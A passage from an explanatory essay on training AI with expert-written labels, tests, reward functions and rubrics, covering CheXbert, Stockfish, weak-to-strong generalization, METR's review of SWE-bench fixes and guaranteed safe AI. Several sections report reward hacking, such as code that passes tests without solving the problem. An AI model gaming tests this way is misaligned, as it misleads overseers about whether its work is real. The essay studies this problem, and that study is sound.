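Since then, researchers have given language models much of this work. Language models write some functions that assign incorrect labels, and *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) uses a small set of labeled examples to repair them. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) reports that automated methods often introduce noisy, redundant or conflicting functions. *DALL* (2026) uses language models to correct labels and refine functions, but keeps people involved because fully automated labeling is often unreliable. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) replaces the voting with a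 leading language model that judges each candidate in context, though people still label the examples used to test the result.

### Chest X-ray reports

Radiologists describe X-rays in prose, so training a system on a large collection of X-rays requires converting the reports into labels. The CheXpert labeler is a program that does this with rules for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. It searches for phrases associated with each observation, then uses the grammar of the sentence to classify the observation as present, absent or uncertain.

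Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, used this labeler as the first of two teachers:

1. The labeler marked 190,460 reports.
2. A language model that had already learned from medical text trained on those labels.
3. The model then trained further on about 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled, together with paraphrases made by translating the reports into German and back.

The researchers tested several versions on 687 reports from a different institution.

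| Source of the labels | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Model trained only on radiologists' labels | 0.705 |
| Rule-based labeler | 0.743 |
| Model trained only on the rules' labels | 0.755 |
| Model trained only on radiologists' labels, with medical text and paraphrases | 0.770 |
| CheXbert: rules' labels, then radiologists' labels | 0.798 |
| A radiologist | 0.805 |

The radiologist's score measures one radiologist's labels against another's, so CheXbert came close to the level at which two specialists agree.

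When the model learned only from the rule-based labeler's output, it was hardly more accurate than the labeler. It reproduced that output on unseen reports with an F-measure of 0.977, and on a test of 9,618 labels it got only eight more right than the labeler did. After training on the radiologists' labels, it got 131 more right.

Some of the mistakes the model avoided were like the random errors at St. Mary's. The labeler missed "cariomegaly", a misspelling of the medical term for an enlarged heart, but the model recognized it. It also correctly labeled a condition that "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain, though no rule covered that phrase. Other mistakes passed from the rules to the model. Both the labeler and the model missed "mildly enlarged heart" and counted a heart as enlarged when the report said it was still within the normal range. CheXbert got these right after training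 on the radiologists' labels. The model trained only on rules also made new mistakes, such as labeling "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as uncertain, probably because of the "and/or".

The rules still seem to have been worth using. The best model without them scored 0.770, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain how much the rules contributed.

More recent projects keep this design but replace the rules with a language model. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) trained a small labeler this way for 76 kinds of abnormality, compared with 13 in a similar earlier system. *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach and describes rule-based labelers as often brittle.

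Labels can be accurate overall but have errors concentrated in one category. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared the labels of a large public collection of chest CT scans with labels that GPT-5.4 produced from the same reports. The two sets agreed 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed some of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 general cases and 91 of 99 cases about swollen lymph nodes. A system trained on the original labels could learn the lymph node errors, and an average score would barely reveal them.

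A trained model can be much more accurate than rules. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tested ways of checking whether a report agrees with an image classifier's scores. In a controlled test, a small language model trained on 1,816 examples was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for rules that used the same evidence. Radiologists have not yet judged the model's warnings on real reports.

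### Stockfish

In chess, a teacher's mistakes can be corrected without asking an expert. A chess program looks several moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Until 2020, Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, made these estimates with code that experts had written around chess concepts and developers had tuned by playing test games.

In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced that a small neural network could do the same job as the hand-written evaluation code. The network had trained on the scores that this code, combined with search, gave to millions of positions "at moderate search depth".

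Suppose White is a knight ahead, so the code rates the position as good for White, but Black can win White's queen in three moves. The search plays out those moves and applies the code to the resulting position. With the queen gone, even a crude count of the pieces shows that Black is winning. That score becomes the training label for the original position, so the network learns to recognize immediately that Black is winning, which the code could find only by looking ahead.

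In 60,000 fast games against the version of Stockfish with hand-written evaluation, the neural version gained 92.8 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. It scored 63%, counting a draw as half a win. With more time and processing power, the gain was 89.5 points. The neural version won these matches even though the hand-written version could also search ahead. According to Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the neural version examined half as many positions per second, so its better estimates more than made up for less searching.

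The Stockfish project gives no separate figure for how much of the gain came from search in the training data, but search probably accounted for most of it. A network trained on the code's immediate estimates would have been unlikely to surpass them, and it would have run more slowly than the code.

Another chess program provides some indirect evidence. *Stormphrax 1.0.0, implemented NNUE* (2023) describes a series of networks that began with random numbers and learned from the program's games against itself. The resulting network replaced the hand-written evaluation of an earlier program, Polaris. In 1,000 test games of a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, it won 907 and lost 35. Search and game results can therefore provide a training signal without a hand-written evaluation, although these test games don't measure what they contributed to Stockfish.

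Stockfish's hand-written evaluation code remained useful for a while. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers soon switched to a hybrid that used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster old code otherwise, which added about 20 Elo points. But the network kept improving, and the developers removed the old code in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to rely entirely on neural networks.

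The rules of chess made this possible, because they determine exactly what each move does and who has won. The emergency physician's program has no equivalent rules, so it can't simulate the next three hours for a patient with chest pain to check whether "can wait" was a mistake.

### Strong students with weak teachers

A learner may also use what it already knows to correct its teacher's mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and outperforms that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

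They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the results. They then trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. EleutherAI, which ran follow-up experiments, describes the main measure, performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy.

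An earlier version of the paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), gives detailed results for plain training on the teacher's labels:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
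| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the closest to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst results. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell, because the student began to copy the teacher's mistakes before finishing one pass through the training data. On all three tasks, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is another sign of copying. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

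The researchers reduced the copying on language tasks by changing the training objective to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when trained with a teacher at the level of GPT-2. Of the methods EleutherAI tried, only this one showed possible signs of helping consistently. It depends on the student already having the relevant knowledge, and it could also make the student more confident in its mistakes.

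These results are probably too optimistic for models that learn from expert-written rules. The teachers were neural networks, whose mistakes can be hard for another network to copy. In the researchers' initial experiments, students improved more on their teachers when the mistakes were harder to copy. A ten-line rule's mistakes are about as easy to copy as any, and the model trained on the CheXpert labeler's output copied nearly all of it.

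Theory supports the same conclusion. For a simple kind of learner and squared error, the student's error is the sum of the error it would have even with perfect labels, because of its own limitations, and the part of the teacher's error that it can reproduce. Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the teacher's error has a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student's error with perfect labels is 2. The student's total error is then 3 if it can reproduce only the small part, and 6 if it can reproduce only the large part, which is worse than the teacher's.

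So if a learner can't reproduce most of a rule's mistakes, that rule may be a better teacher than a more accurate one. Finding the best teacher takes some correct labels, but Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many candidate teachers there are and how they differ, not on the learner's size. Their proofs cover learners whose output changes in proportion to the labels, so they don't apply to ordinary training of a whole language model.

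All of this applies to rules that supply labels. If a rule supplies rewards instead, a stronger learner may become better at exploiting the rule's mistakes (reward hacking) rather than at ignoring them.

### Assumptions that people can read

CheXbert has more than 100 million parameters, so a radiologist can't read it to find out what it learned beyond the rules. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed keeping such lessons in writing. His example is a set of past forecasts with known outcomes and a set of important questions about the coming years. A neural network trained on the old questions might carry the wrong lessons over to the new ones. Christiano's alternative works roughly as follows:

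1. A search looks for a text, *Z*, that states background assumptions and lessons. A good *Z* is plausible to people and helps them predict the known outcomes.
2. People use *Z* to answer a random sample of the new questions.
3. A model learns to predict the people's answers, then answers the rest of the new questions.

The model only has to handle more questions of the kind it trained on. Going from old questions to new ones depends on *Z* and the people who apply it.

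People can write parts of *Z*, but the method searches for a good text, so it isn't limited to what experts think to write down. A person also applies *Z*, whereas a labeling function runs as code. If *Z* didn't cover pallor, a physician using it could still decide that the pale 38-year-old was urgent, and the model could learn from that decision. But the model would also learn any mistakes that physicians consistently make.

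*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a simplified account of the idea, describes it as more a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano later expressed doubts too, writing in comments on the original post that *Z* might have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network" for the method to compete with ordinary training. An expert would find such a text about as hard to check as the network itself.

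## What goes wrong when an AI is rewarded by expert-written tests and reward functions?

An expert-written test or function that is accurate enough to label data may still be a bad reward, because the AI being trained then produces the cases to be scored. Training makes any high-scoring output more likely, even if the high score is a mistake.

### How a small error grows

Suppose an AI writes dosage calculators for a hospital, and a pharmacist has written a test that checks each calculator's answers for 30 patients. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard. There is also a shortcut, which is to store the right answers for those 30 patients without calculating anything. Before training, the AI's programs turn out like this:

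| Task | Correct | Wrong, but passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |

Suppose a test passes every correct program, but also passes incorrect programs that take a shortcut, which make up 1% of all programs. Training makes passing programs more likely relative to failing ones. It favors correct programs and shortcuts by the same factor, because they earn the same reward.

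| Factor by which training favors passing programs | Pass the test | Correct | Wrong, but pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 21.1% | 20.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 43.1% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 75.6% | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

Training was worthwhile, since it raised the share of correct programs from 20% to 53%. But between the last two rows, the pass rate rises by 24 points and the share of correct programs by only 3, so nearly all of the late improvement in the pass rate is false. The test's accuracy has fallen from 99% to 53%, even though the test hasn't changed. The drop comes mostly from the hard tasks, where shortcuts were ten times as common as real solutions from the start. In practice, an AI that gets better at easy tasks may also find more real solutions to hard ones, but it may get better at finding shortcuts too.

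Learned rewards have the same problem. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its test data and still produce a system that behaves badly, mainly because training changes which cases come up. It also proves that a low enough error rules this out. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a substitute reward has to meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize, and that natural ways of simplifying the true reward often don't meet them.

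Developers of leading AI models have found reward hacking in their own training, including code written to satisfy the tests without solving the problem.

### Code that passes the tests but not review

The best evidence on how much tests and experts disagree comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users or developers reported in open-source projects. An AI changes the project's code to fix a problem, and an automated grader runs tests on the result.

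In March 2026, the research organization METR published a study of whether the changes that pass are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people.

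The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so expert judgment is a noisy standard too. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

The maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while the maintainers would have accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

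The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- The change didn't fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds. The third is harder to test because it depends on what the people who look after the project find easy to read and maintain.

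The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where this had happened. The sample is small and wasn't random, but it suggests that passing these tests is close to necessary for a good change and far from sufficient. Passing a bad change is the more dangerous error in a reward because it teaches the system to repeat what it did, whereas rejecting a good one only loses a chance to learn.

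METR didn't train any system on the tests, so its study shows how much opportunity they leave for reward hacking, but not how much reward hacking would result from training on them. The evidence from successive models is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests and didn't work. The next two Claude models improved mostly by having less serious failures and writing better code. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments seemed to widen over time, but this trend was weak and disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

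METR also says the study doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the code after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the old human changes. The gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. The project with the 43-point gap had only one reviewer, so its result may partly reflect how strict that person was.

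The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and much stronger models have come out since. One of the researchers, Joel Becker, commented that even a two- to tenfold gap in performance closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This is a good reason to expect newer models to write more acceptable code, but a weaker reason to expect the tests to become a better guide to which code is acceptable, since a more capable model may also be better at finding gaps in the tests.

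### Tests that reject good work

Other tests are too strict. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same kind, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Experienced software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken.

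Some of the tests were too lenient, but others required details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, a test for a dosage calculator might accept "5 mg" but reject "5.0 mg" when the instructions don't specify a format. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. The author of such a test already has a solution in mind and may not notice which parts of it are optional. The laser builders who insisted on precisely machined electrodes made a similar mistake.

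If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score about 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed a substantial number of broken tasks. They may have passed lenient tests with incomplete work, or guessed what a strict test required. Training on such tasks would reward guessing what the test's author had in mind.

OpenAI recommended this benchmark after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. It also says AI agents now make such faults much easier to find, so developers may be able to remove many of them before using the tests in training.

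### How specialists write reward functions

Tests usually give a pass or a fail. A reward function can also give partial credit along the way, which helps a system learn faster but gives the expert writing the function more to get wrong. Experts mostly write reward functions by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the system behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 specialists, 92% of whom had written their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight research teams that described how they had written their reward functions had also used trial and error.

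Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, write reward functions for a simple game. A simulated animal lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each of 200 steps it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it fed for as many steps as possible.

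Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants wrote something more elaborate. One chose these numbers:

| State of the animal | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
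| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The participant had ranked the states by how good they seemed, but reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the animal gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, then becomes thirsty and walks back. It earns

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps. If it had stayed at the water and kept drinking, it would have been thirsty about a tenth of the time and earned about

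28 × (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1) = 4.8.

The best strategy under this reward is to stand at the water and never eat.

Of the 30 reward functions, 25 encoded the task correctly when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues attribute the errors to ranking states, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The participants may have judged the states well, but the algorithm adds up hundreds of rewards, so the numbers also had to make sense when summed.

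Participants also fitted their reward functions too closely to one way of training. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. The researchers retrained standard algorithms on every function these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, with at least one algorithm, an abandoned function did much better than the submitted one. One participant abandoned a function that scored 138,092 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

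In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a system learned from them, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12. If someone adjusts a reward function until it works, its success may therefore depend on the training setup.

This was one artificial game, and each session lasted only an hour. But real tasks are more complicated, and the people who write them often have no exact measure of success to compare the reward with.

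Earlier comparisons showed that people write much better rules when they can see their mistakes. Trial and error shows authors only the mistakes that appear in the situations they try. Here, participants tried about four reward functions each, and each training run used a single layout. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes searching for situations that would expose a fault. One such situation was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where a simulated self-driving car crashed. A standard measure of difficulty would have rated that road as easy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a check of whether a reward function ranks behavior in the same order as a person does. Like ripple-down rules, both methods use an expert's time to correct faults in what the expert wrote.

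### Treating a reward as evidence

Another approach is to accept that the written reward will be wrong and change how the AI interprets it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what its author wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She designs its reward picturing only grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about, and the shortest path crosses it.

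The method assumes that Alice's reward produces good behavior in the place she designed it for. It makes a written reward more likely, given what she intended, in proportion to

exp(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is the average value, by her true intentions, of what the robot would do on her original map if it followed the written reward. The number *β* expresses how good a designer she is. The robot then works backward with Bayes' rule from the reward she wrote to the rewards she might have meant.

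Her original map had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whether she loved lava or hated it. The reward she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and the robot can take five steps across a square of lava or nine steps around it. Taken literally, the reward gives 5 points for crossing and 1 for going around. But if the right penalty for lava could be anything from 0 to 20 points, crossing could score as low as −15. A robot that chooses the route with the best worst case goes around.

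The same reasoning could help with the blank oxygen fields in the emergency department. If every record was complete when the physician wrote the triage program, the program provides no evidence about how to handle a blank. A cautious system would not assume that leaving the field blank is a safe way to earn a reward.

In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when nobody had given them a way to recognize lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. The robots using the method found it harder to infer the intended reward, because they had to infer it from behavior on terrain that the program had already classified.

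Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. They suggest that it should ask its designer about uncertain cases, which would mean relying on the designer's direct judgment again. Their method also assumes that designers make random errors, while Booth and colleagues found a systematic one. Still, at least 11 of the 30 rewards in the hunger game worked in the easy layout and failed in the hardest one, which is the kind of failure the method was meant to address. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the method by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment, then inferring a common intention from all of them.

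### When the checker is the standard

Sometimes passing the check is exactly what the author wanted. For example, a proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless the checker has a bug, no amount of training can produce an invalid proof that passes. Chess is similar because its rules define checkmate as a win.

A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can examine a program that short without having to understand the proofs it checks. This makes proof checkers an excellent training signal. According to Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, models trained on feedback from such programs helped raise the success rate on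 one set of formal problems from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have improved much further since then.

A proof checker guarantees only the statement that somebody wrote down. If a programmer asks only for a proof that a sorting program's output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a program that advises patients.

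Translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop in which one AI translates statements and another tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if the second AI can prove it and it helps prove other results the way the original did. Proof alone would be a poor reward because the translator could make a statement easier to prove by changing its meaning.

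### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts, which could work like this for an AI that manages a power grid (the example is invented):

| Part | What it does | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes what would happen if the AI took an action | How power flows change when a generator starts or a line fails |
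| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The chance of a blackout in the next hour must stay below one in a million |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A proof that a proposed action keeps the risk below that limit |

Experts can write the first two parts by hand, as engineers already do for some aircraft controllers. In more complex settings, an AI would have to learn or draft them, and experts would check the result. Either way, the guarantee depends on what the experts wrote or approved.

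Specifications have an advantage over most reward functions because a system can satisfy them completely. Once the risk of a blackout is below the limit, for example, the system gains nothing by looking for a stranger plan that scores better. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law also applies to specifications, and warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is a powerful planner.

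They also give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Using the formula also requires knowing *ε*, which is difficult if the errors come from things nobody thought to include in the model.

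Critics focus on this dependence on the model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed it on Mars, but those checks did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

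Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if the exact temperature is unpredictable. Ammann also argues that biologists could rule out a dangerous virus without simulating a human body. They could check whether any of its proteins might help it enter a human cell, and reject it if so. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but the added safety would justify losing them.

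This is a good answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to predict exactly, but it is less convincing when experts leave something out. Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by using gene-editing tools to insert a DNA sequence directly into human cells. A rule about how viruses enter cells would miss that, just as the triage rule misses pallor. Ammann also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a safer backup when events depart from the model. That would catch some omissions, but only those that show up in the measurements.

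The two sides disagree less about where the method could work. Ammann thinks it is unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. He thinks it is best suited to fields with well-established science, such as electrical grid management. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety.

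If AI systems learned the world model from data, experts would have to write less. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn models that people can analyze formally. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the observations, the evaluation of plans or later updates.

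The largest practical test of these ideas is a £59 million program funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to demonstrate them mainly in physical systems such as supply chains and energy grids. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the program now focuses on general tools and cybersecurity, because AI has advanced faster than expected and the need there is most urgent. Software also suits formal methods better than physical systems do, since much of what has to be modeled is already code.

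AI can increasingly write the proofs, which leaves experts responsible for the specifications and assumptions. In the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann says that trust will concentrate in these, and lists as a research task helping people state their requirements, even when their knowledge is tacit. One of the program's teams has already interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build its models, much as the builders of expert systems interviewed specialists in the 1970s.

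## Do expert-written rubrics and principles carry judgment into training?

Interviews can produce a usable model of a supply chain, but nobody knows how to formally specify good medical advice. AI developers use rubrics for tasks like giving medical advice.

### Scoring two answers by hand

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The verifier, usually a language model, decides yes or no on each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

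reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights),

where the faults' weights count as positive numbers.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) includes a medical rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, fully correcting the acidity would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but it is safer to start with about 150. Suppose one answer correctly calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. Another just recommends 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

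| Criterion | Weight | "Give 780 mEq" | "Give 150 mEq" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the condition is severe | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fault: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | No |
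| Reward | | 13/23 = 0.57 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The answer that recommends five times the correct dose scores higher because it includes its working. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with four standard ones, which would give the two answers scores of 0.51 and 0.49.

Even that small difference matters. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and each answer gets an "advantage":

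advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If half the group gave the dangerous answer and half the safe one, the dangerous answers would have an advantage of 1 and the safe ones −1, with either set of weights.

An AI model wrote this rubric. A physician might well have made the dangerous dose cost more than one point.

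### How well AI graders agree with physicians

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to develop the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. Physicians also judged whether particular answers met some of the criteria, so researchers can compare an AI grader's verdicts with theirs.

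*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts. Usually two physicians had applied the same criterion to the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Disagreement was more likely when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no more likely when the medical question itself was uncertain.

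So writing a criterion down doesn't settle how to apply it, as Ryle's regress would suggest. This also makes it hard to judge an AI grader's accuracy. The usual measure averages the F-measures for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a smaller model scored 0.698 on the same set of verdicts, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. But in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a study of a Japanese version, physicians scored higher than AI graders on 52 of the English conversations, at 0.73 compared with about 0.67.

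On the Japanese version, two physicians' total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. That is more than the difference between the scores of the two bicarbonate answers.

AI graders therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. This may be enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but it is less reassuring for training, because one AI grader's errors are likely to be more systematic than those of many physicians.

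### Evidence that rubrics can train a model

Gunjal and colleagues, who work for Scale AI, tested rubrics as a training signal. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits if rubrics work. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
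| An AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics worked much better than an AI judge's unaided ratings, but no better than rubrics that an AI model extracted from good answers. This suggests that experts may not need to write the criteria. They could instead write or approve an answer, which is closer to their ordinary work, and an AI model could turn it into a rubric.

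The test favored rubrics because HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of physicians' rubrics. In the main experiments, the same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly.

In the last three rows of the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up weighted verdicts. In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. As in Dawes's studies of formulas, what the criteria covered mattered more than how they were weighted.

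*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for human-written rubrics. The researchers work for Surge AI, another seller of training data. Its experts wrote 1,000 tasks, such as scheduling meetings under many conditions, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of the tasks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
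|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on held-out tasks | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

Other organizations wrote AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, which test instruction following, so the model hadn't simply learned Surge's style of grading. A gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF from 900 examples is impressive, but it comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on AI-written rubrics for the same tasks or on the experts' direct judgments. The result therefore shows that experts' rubrics can work, but not that they were necessary. The tasks also mostly test whether a model can keep track of many requirements, which is easier to put into words than whether a diagnosis is sound.

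How Surge's experts wrote their criteria may matter as much as their expertise. Before writing any, they read several AI answers and restated what the user wanted and why. Suppose someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

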